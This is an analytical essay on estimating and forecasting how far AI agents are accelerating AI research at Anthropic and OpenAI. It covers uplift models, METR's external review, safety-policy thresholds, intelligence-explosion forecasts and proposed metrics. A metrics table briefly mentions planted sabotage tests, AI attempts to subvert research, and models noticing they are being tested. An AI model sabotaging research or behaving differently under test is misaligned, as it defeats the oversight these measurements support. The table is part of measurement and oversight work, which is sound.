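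Anthropic also tested its models' research judgement. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's actual choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had instead made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

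Anthropic later began to measure automation directly, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading corresponds to level 4, where AI does most of a task under supervision. At 26%, Anthropic was about halfway to the point where AI supplies most of the labour. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index relies on Slack messages and other internal documents, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic is concerned about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

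### From lines of code to research output

The eightfold rise in code may still be evidence about uplift. In mid-2026, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out how much could be inferred from it. The conclusion is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of the model,

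U = M^β

where U is uplift, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This version assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is exactly 1. If it isn't, researchers will change how they divide their time, and the growth in code becomes

M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1)

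where g is the factor by which AI speeds up each hour of coding. Kwa solved the model for a range of elasticities, keeping M at 8 and β at 0.5.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

Uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. That speed-up frees a lot of time for everything else. When code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount. The two effects almost cancel out when M, the multiple by which code output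 grew, is close to e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is 8.

The estimate is more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 after asking people what seemed reasonable. If researchers had spent less than a third of their time coding, the simple formula would give an uplift below 2, since the cube root of 8 is 2.

AI may also help less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa assumed a much smaller speed-up for such code than for low-stakes code, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

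A more serious objection is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per person to 4.4, and the uplift to about 2. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times by the middle of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so wordier code can explain only a small part of the later growth.

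Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful, such as a web page for watching an agent work, because it takes almost no effort or because they enjoy it. A reader's comment on Kwa's note describes a related problem in product development, where teams can test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

After these objections, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. It would be higher if AI also helped with other work; a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. The argument makes an uplift well below 2 look unlikely, but only if most of the new code is useful, and Anthropic has not published the data needed to check that.

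### Asking people about uplift

Survey estimates vary more widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median reported gain with Mythos Preview was fourfold, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a larger and more detailed survey that spring, METR asked engineers and researchers from many organisations how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. According to Kwa, the typical answer was around twofold.

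People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR cited this result in May 2026, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

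A trial that randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI would be more reliable, but such trials have become hard to run. METR reported in February 2026 that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while their agents ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

For its November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much (1 ÷ 0.6). That is much lower than most direct estimates of uplift. It may be too low, because some respondents may have assumed they could still use older agents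 or valued their colleagues for reasons other than output.

The highest productivity estimate comes from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in October 2026, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double the staff estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

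### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the only one of these records from outside the companies. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at the company's invitation. It accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

Anthropic let METR's staff see test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and agent spending, estimates of efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees. In return, Anthropic could remove anything confidential from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't check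 much of the reasoning behind them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader judgement is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

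Outsiders cannot see part of this acceleration. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR thought a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. METR calls this number very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

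If the 80% refers to the increase in pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. In that case, other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6, which is a large effect but less than a doubling.

The effect of a breakthrough could also last longer than this reasoning suggests. If an improvement adopted in 2025 has benefits that grow with scale, as the transformer's do, it could keep scores rising faster even if compute grew at the same rate as before, so ruling out faster compute growth does not rule out this explanation. METR saw efficiency data that might rule it out, but that data is not public.

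METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the review ended, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, although most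 who worked on the project accepted the doubling.

OpenAI's records show much less acceleration. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the same index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The two figures come from different versions of the index, and Epoch AI's may already include some acceleration. Even so, if heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI's pace would probably exceed the field's by more.

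### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, concluded from the review that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

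In April, Anthropic said that the acceleration due to AI was well short of a doubling. In August, it reported that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already reached it.

Anthropic then changed its position and told investors in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns where research is heading. The filing is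 therefore a forecast and adds little evidence that the pace had already doubled.

### How a twelvefold uplift can produce a doubled pace

Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in the same month that METR estimated that the pace had doubled. Both figures can be roughly right, although the 12 is probably too high. It comes from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought, and METR considers it very weak evidence.

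The tasks may also have changed. Suppose a researcher used to finish one important analysis a day and now finishes one plus 11 minor checks, each worth a tenth as much. The researcher completes 12 times as many tasks, but their total value is only 2.1 times what it was (1 + 11 × 0.1). A researcher who estimates uplift from how long today's work would take by hand could honestly report 12.

The figures also cover different periods. The polls cover October 2026, when staff had Anthropic's newest internal model, while the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025. The company had much weaker models for the first half of that year. If the high uplift is real, some of its effect will appear only in models that Anthropic had not finished training by October 2026.

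Even a correct figure for uplift would overstate the gain in pace, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

The table applies it to four estimates of uplift, assuming compute grows at its usual rate. The last column uses the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −1, which caps the pace at twice the old rate.

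| Uplift | Basis | Pace, Greenblatt's formula | Pace, CES with ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | OpenAI's headcount question | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 2.8× | Kwa's simple model | 1.8× | 1.5× |
| 4× | Anthropic's poll, March | 2.1× | 1.6× |
| 12× | Anthropic's polls, October | 3.9× | 1.8× |

METR's figure of 1.9 is consistent with two situations. If Greenblatt's formula is right, the true uplift for staff was about 3, and more research labour would keep speeding up progress. If the stricter formula is right, the true uplift could be 12, but progress would already be near its maximum speed, and better agents would add almost nothing. METR did not find bottlenecks, which favours Greenblatt's formula, but only weakly because METR has doubts about that finding.

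### What the companies disclose about the kind of progress

Most of the examples that the companies have chosen to publish are bespoke work, useful only to the company it was done for. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. OpenAI's cheaper serving software is a similar case.

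One of Anthropic's examples looks more like original research. Agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. They tried to close the gap between the performance the weak supervisor could produce and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to the large models Anthropic sells.

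Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On this view, agents can supply most of the labour behind progress without having any deep ideas. This is consistent with METR's interviews, in which staff said that research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted them, and that fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the speedup. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

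METR saw data that could separate bespoke from general progress, with separate histories of efficiency in pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference, data and the use of chips, but Anthropic did not let it publish that breakdown. A company whose gains came mainly from faster inference and better use of its chips would be making a different kind of progress from one whose pretraining methods were improving at every scale.

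McCandlish said Anthropic had removed details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This weakly suggests that some of the gains are general, since rivals would learn little from fixes to Anthropic's own code. But the details could equally describe how Anthropic organises its agents, which would help a rival make improvements tailored to its own systems. He promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

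OpenAI discloses even less about its methods. It reports the number of agents, their cost and success rates, and which researchers credited people with the central ideas. It does not report what the ideas were, how much each contributed, or whether any of them worked on more than one model.

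## How to build a forecast of the pace

METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, but that figure describes the recent past. A forecast of the next few years needs to start with a baseline rate of software progress and an estimate of how much extra research labour raises it at first. It also needs a value of r, to show whether the pace keeps rising, and an allowance for limits. All of these inputs are uncertain, so the forecast should be a range.

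### A worked example

The baseline should come from years when people did nearly all the research. A forecaster who instead multiplied Anthropic's 2026 pace by the expected effect of AI would count part of that effect twice, because that pace already includes some of it. The baseline could be, for example, a fourfold yearly gain in software efficiency, which lies between the published estimates of 2.1× and 10×.

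The first speed-up is how many times faster progress becomes when a company adds automated researchers, before new ideas become harder to find. If it is 4, which is about what the CES formula gives for thirty times the labour when ρ is −0.2, software efficiency initially doubles eight times a year.

After that, the pace depends on r. If n is the number of doublings since the start, then

dn/dt = 8 × 2^(β(r−1)n)

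A forecaster who takes r from years of growing compute should first multiply it by labour's weight in research.

If r is 1, software doubles eight times in the first year. If β is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the exponent is −0.1n, and the equation gives 10 × log₂(1 + 0.555t) doublings after t years, or 6.4 in the first year. If r is 1.2 instead, it gives −10 × log₂(1 − 0.555t), or 11.7 in the first year. The table also includes results for a lower and a higher first speed-up.

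| First speed-up | 1 year, r = 0.8 | 1 year, r = 1 | 1 year, r = 1.2 | 3 years, r = 0.8 | 3 years, r = 1 | 3 years, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 24 | infinite after 1.8 years |
| 8 | 10.8 | 16 | infinite after 0.9 years | 21.1 | 48 | infinite after 0.9 years |

Within a year, the first speed-up usually matters more than r. Raising the first speed-up from 2 to 8 with r at 1 gives four times as many doublings, while raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 with a first speed-up of 4 gives less than twice as many. Over three years, r usually matters more. A first speed-up of 2 with r at 1.2 produces more progress than a first speed-up of 8 with r at 0.8. A twelve-month forecast should therefore concentrate on how much AI helps research now, and a five-year forecast should give more weight to r.

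These figures cover software alone. Suppose software and compute each normally contribute two doublings a year to overall progress, and compute keeps growing at that rate. If software speeds up to eight doublings a year, the total rises from four to ten, so AI as a whole improves 2.5 times as fast as usual, although software improves 4 times as fast.

### How far software can improve

The equation gives infinite values because it has no ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adds a ceiling they call the effective limit, which is the most that any software could get out of a given amount of compute. For example, no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a leading scientist.

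Nobody knows where the limit is, but Davidson and Houlden guess its distance by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, and suppose that training the first AI able to fully automate AI research would take 10²⁸, or 10,000 times as many. To allow for uncertainty, they use a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times. They then guess how much more efficient than human learning AI training could become.

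| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better-presented material | 3–300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of the variation between people | 3–10× |
| A better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Copies that share information directly, without language | 3–10× |

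The largest gain comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, while the rule calls for around 20 tokens per parameter. If the rule applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain with about 30,000 times less compute. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may follow a very different rule.

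The gains multiply to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10¹⁰ because 10¹⁴ looks extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times above the first fully automated researchers. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. By comparison, the largest measured gain they cite is a hundredfold over three years.

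In their simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. The next table applies this to the worked example, with a first speed-up of 4 and a limit at 10¹¹ times the starting level, or about 37 doublings away. The immediate effect of extra labour (β × r) stays at its starting value.

| r at the start | 1 year, no limit | 1 year, with limit | 3 years, no limit | 3 years, with limit |
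|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.3 | 24 | 14.5 |
| 1.2 | 11.7 | 9.4 | infinite | 18.9 |

Even a distant limit changes the forecast a good deal. When r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about six doublings, and the pace never gets more than 25% above its starting level. With a limit, the range of r affects a three-year forecast about as much as the range of initial speed-ups does. When r starts at 1, that range of speed-ups gives 10 to 18 doublings. So r dominates a long forecast only if returns stay high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden warn that their assumption that returns decline steadily could be badly wrong, because returns might collapse far from the limit or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of it.

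### Stating the uncertainty

A forecaster can turn the first table into a probability forecast by assigning a probability to each value of the first speed-up and of r. Suppose the first speed-up has a 25% chance of being 2, a 50% chance of being 4 and a 25% chance of being 8, and r has the same chances of being 0.8, 1 and 1.2. If the two are independent, there is a 25% chance of fewer than five doublings in the first year and about a 38% chance of ten or more. Ten doublings equal five years of software progress at the baseline rate.

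The two inputs are probably not independent. If experiments depend heavily on compute, extra labour achieves less at first and r is lower too. If the low values always occurred together, and the high values did too, the chances of the slowest and fastest outcomes in the table would each rise from 6% to 25%. Treating the inputs as independent can therefore make a forecast look more certain than it is.

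### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that has just automated its AI research, with the same 900-fold increase in labour as in the 2024 interviews. The company adds no chips, and it never pauses for safety checks or to let its staff catch up. The simulation draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
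| r, for labour on fixed chips | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in years of usual progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software then sets the length of the next:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Software had been doubling every three months by their measure, so an initial eightfold speed-up cuts this to about 11 days. At the median values, the second doubling takes 3% less time than the first. Three months is short because any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI counts as a doubling, including improvements that make the AI more capable.

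The inputs depend a good deal on judgement. For the first speed-up, the five researchers interviewed in 2024 implied a factor of 10 when asked about overall progress, but 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. For r, they adjusted the image-recognition estimate much as Eth and Davidson had, and got a median of 1.2.

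| Average pace over the period, relative to usual AI progress | Chance over one year | Chance over four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 times | about 60% | – |
| At least 9 times (3 years of progress) | – | about 40% |
| At least 10 times | about 20% | – |
| At least 30 times (10 years of progress) | – | about 10% |

They do not expect progress to average 30 times the usual pace over a whole year without a major paradigm change. That pace would require software to improve by a factor of about 10³⁰, far beyond their guess at the limit.

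Usual AI progress here includes the contribution of growing compute, which they put at half of the total. With chips fixed, software must therefore make six years of progress in one year to produce three years of overall progress. The worked example just misses this threefold pace even with r at 1.2 and no limit. Its 11.7 doublings equal 5.9 years of software progress, or 2.9 years of overall progress.

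The 60% depends on the assumption that labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means compute never caps the pace. With ρ at −0.4, the CES function would cap the speed-up at 5.7 times, which is below their median initial speed-up. A real company would probably keep buying chips, though, which would raise the cap. Adding time for training runs hardly changed the results. When they simulated a gradual approach to full automation, the chance of a year of tenfold progress rose from 18% to 32%, but that version also started with a higher r and a more distant limit.

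### What forecasters expected

Davidson and Houlden's probabilities apply only once AI has automated AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study published in August 2025, instead asked for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting on general questions.

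The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

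These answers are compatible with Davidson and Houlden's 60%. A forecaster who thought full automation had a one-in-three chance of happening early enough, and a 60% chance of tripling the pace if it did, would arrive at 20%. But the sample was tiny, and METR found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

### How two forecasts fared in 2026

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published enough of his reasoning to show where a forecast can go wrong. In late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he predicted that AI would make engineers at AI companies about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He expected overall progress that year to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

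In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out how he converts uplift into overall pace. Two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one third from larger training runs, so

overall pace = ⅔ × (labour uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

where compute grows at its usual rate. His best guess for uplift was about 1.55, which gives an overall pace of 1.18. A fourfold uplift would give about 1.75. He thought that very unlikely, but wrote that it would halve his median time until AI matched the value of human researchers, from five years to two and a half.

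METR's estimate for October was much higher, though the low end of its range matched the top of Greenblatt's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes METR's findings to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, that would require an uplift of about 3.7. Anthropic's staff had stronger models in October than in April, which may account for part of the difference. The rest would mean that Greenblatt underestimated uplift or its effect on progress, or that METR's estimate is too high.

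In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he had already reported that models could handle far longer programming jobs than he had expected, as long as the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The time horizon on such jobs was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be four times as long. He nearly doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from 15% to a little under 30%.

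The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly. Its forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved the median date of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

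Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler method in August. They extrapolate coding uplift minus 1, the extra output that AI provides, and assume that it grows exponentially. The target is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the extra output doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20:

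5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That points to May 2028. The group's full model also simulates training runs, which somewhat slows the later acceleration. At the time, the AI Futures Project judged that actual events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

METR's review of Anthropic changed that view within three months. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had expected this milestone soonest of the group, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

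This is a large change to base on one very uncertain estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a great deal. In the August calculation, if the extra output doubled every 3.5 months instead of every five, the automated coder would arrive six months earlier, in November 2027.

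Other evidence points to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, compares the forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on time horizons, but it does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses different evidence from a different company.

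A forecast can also predict very large effects without an early explosion. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions and current trends in compute and algorithms. Its median date for more than 99% automation of AI research is late 2032, and most of its simulations show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. METR published it in February, before its review of Anthropic.

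### Common errors

It is easy to mistake uplift for pace, partly because people use "uplift" for several different things. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that engineers' current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI. But he thought AI was worth only as much to them as working 1.6 times as fast, because they had taken on some low-value tasks. He estimated that AI sped up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

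Forecasters also disagree about how to convert uplift into pace. Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of about 5 to double the pace of AI progress, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. Anthropic wrote in April that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, which would be about 40 if the observed figure was the fourfold gain in its staff survey. Forecasters should therefore state what their uplift figure measures and show each step from that figure to the pace.

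Another error is to count many copies of a weak researcher as a strong one. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers can run 20 million AI copies, or 20,000 per researcher. With p at 0.3, software progress would be about 20 times as fast if each copy were as good as a human researcher. If it takes 100 copies to do one researcher's work, progress would be only about 5 times as fast, and even this lower estimate assumes the copies can do every essential task.

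Making researchers faster also speeds up progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, having thirty times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having the original workforce think thirty times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Reaching 5.5 times by adding researchers alone would take about 290 times the original workforce.

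Forecasters can also go wrong by using one rate for both the fall in training compute needed to match an existing model and the improvement of the best models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The older estimate for pretraining was threefold a year. Developers who are catching up can copy known methods or train on a stronger model's outputs, but neither helps the leading company surpass its own best model.

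A forecaster needs one rate for cost and another for capability, as in Tadepalli's model. Using the 16-fold rate as the baseline in the worked example would mean four doublings a year instead of two, which would double every forecast with r at 1. Using the threefold rate for everything would understate how quickly the cost of copying what was recently the best AI researcher falls.

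## Which measurements would show the change

Companies publish a lot about how much work their agents do, much less about how quickly their software improves, and almost nothing about what the improvements are. An observer needs all three, because agents could do most of the research without speeding it up, and research could speed up and still produce the same kinds of improvements as before.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

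*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, which cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still supervise the work.

| Metric | What it captures | Who could supply it | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | What AI could automate | Companies, outside testers | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
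| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Companies, outside testers | Expensive, and results depend on the people chosen |
| Planted sabotage | How often checks catch a misbehaving AI | Companies | Does not show whether AI would misbehave unprompted |
| Tests for harmful tendencies | How much supervision AI needs | Companies, outside testers | Models may notice that they are in a test |
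| Compute needed for a fixed score | Software progress | Companies, outside researchers | Does not show the cause, or whether top scores are rising |
| Staff surveys | Reported uplift | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | Who sets the direction | Companies | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks have moved to AI | Companies, with tracking software | Hours do not measure output |
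| Defects in AI's work | Whether supervision is keeping up | Companies | Misses defects that nobody finds |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much supervision AI needs | Companies | Misses successful concealment |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether AI replaces people | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Division of compute | How much goes to automated researchers | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Customer demand also changes it |
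| Compute's share of research spending | The shift from labour to machines | Companies | Larger training runs raise it too |
| Actions AI may take without approval | Formal independence | Companies | Practice may differ from the rules |

Some of these metrics are much more useful in combination. Suppose a company spends $30 million on researchers and $70 million on compute, then raises its compute budget to $170 million. Compute's share of research spending rises from 70% to 85%. If the extra money pays for a larger training run, AI may be doing no more of the research than before, but if it pays for agents, AI is probably doing far more. Distinguishing these cases requires data on how the company divides its compute between training runs and agents.

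Falling staff numbers could be a sign of automation, but rising numbers would not be good evidence against it, because people can become more valuable to a company while it still needs them for a few essential tasks. Chan and colleagues also warn that automating the last of these tasks might speed up progress dramatically but hardly change the metrics.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the growth rate of efficiency was the most useful number for judging whether an acceleration could sustain itself. Knowing the exact growth of research labour would remove 11% of the uncertainty. METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress, but knowing its exact growth would remove almost no uncertainty, because METR's data already give its growth rate fairly precisely and capability seldom prevented an explosion in the simulations.

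### What each kind of progress would look like

None of the 14 metrics distinguishes custom techniques from general methods. The table's predictions for each of the four possible kinds of progress are based on the economics of cheap labour and scarce compute. No company has published the data needed to test them.

| Measurement | Many bespoke techniques | A few general methods | A new paradigm | The same mix, but faster |
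|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of improvements | Many more, and the typical gain shrinks | A few large gains supply most of the total | A sudden break, after which old comparisons may fail | More of every size, in the old proportions |
| Transfer to other models and scales | Most gains shrink or disappear | Gains survive, and some grow with scale | New methods work widely, while many old techniques stop applying | The same share survives as before |
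| Cost of a fixed ability compared with top capability | Cost falls faster than top capability rises | Both improve faster | New abilities appear, perhaps at a high cost at first | Both improve faster, in the old proportion |
| Complexity of training code | Rises quickly, with many special cases | Stays level or falls as old techniques become unnecessary | Falls at first, as developers replace old code | Rises in step with progress |
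| Split of compute between experiments and automated researchers | More for automated researchers, with many cheap tests | More for experiments, especially large ones | Many small tests of radical ideas, then a few very large runs | More for automated researchers, but the same mix of experiments |

A raw count of improvements can mislead because a company can report one change as ten. A better statistic is the largest improvement's share of the year's total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose software efficiency rises fourfold in each of two years. In the first year, a new method doubles efficiency and 35 changes of 2% double it again, so the largest improvement accounts for half of the gain. In the second, 140 changes of 1% produce all of the gain, and the largest accounts for only 0.7%.

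The most direct test is whether improvements transfer to other settings, because a bespoke technique by definition has little use elsewhere. A company could choose 50 of the year's improvements at random, apply them to a model ten times larger or to another type of chip, and measure how much of the gain remained. The choice should be random because people tend to publish their best results. The company should also repeat the test with improvements from 2023, since nobody knows how many of those would have transferred.

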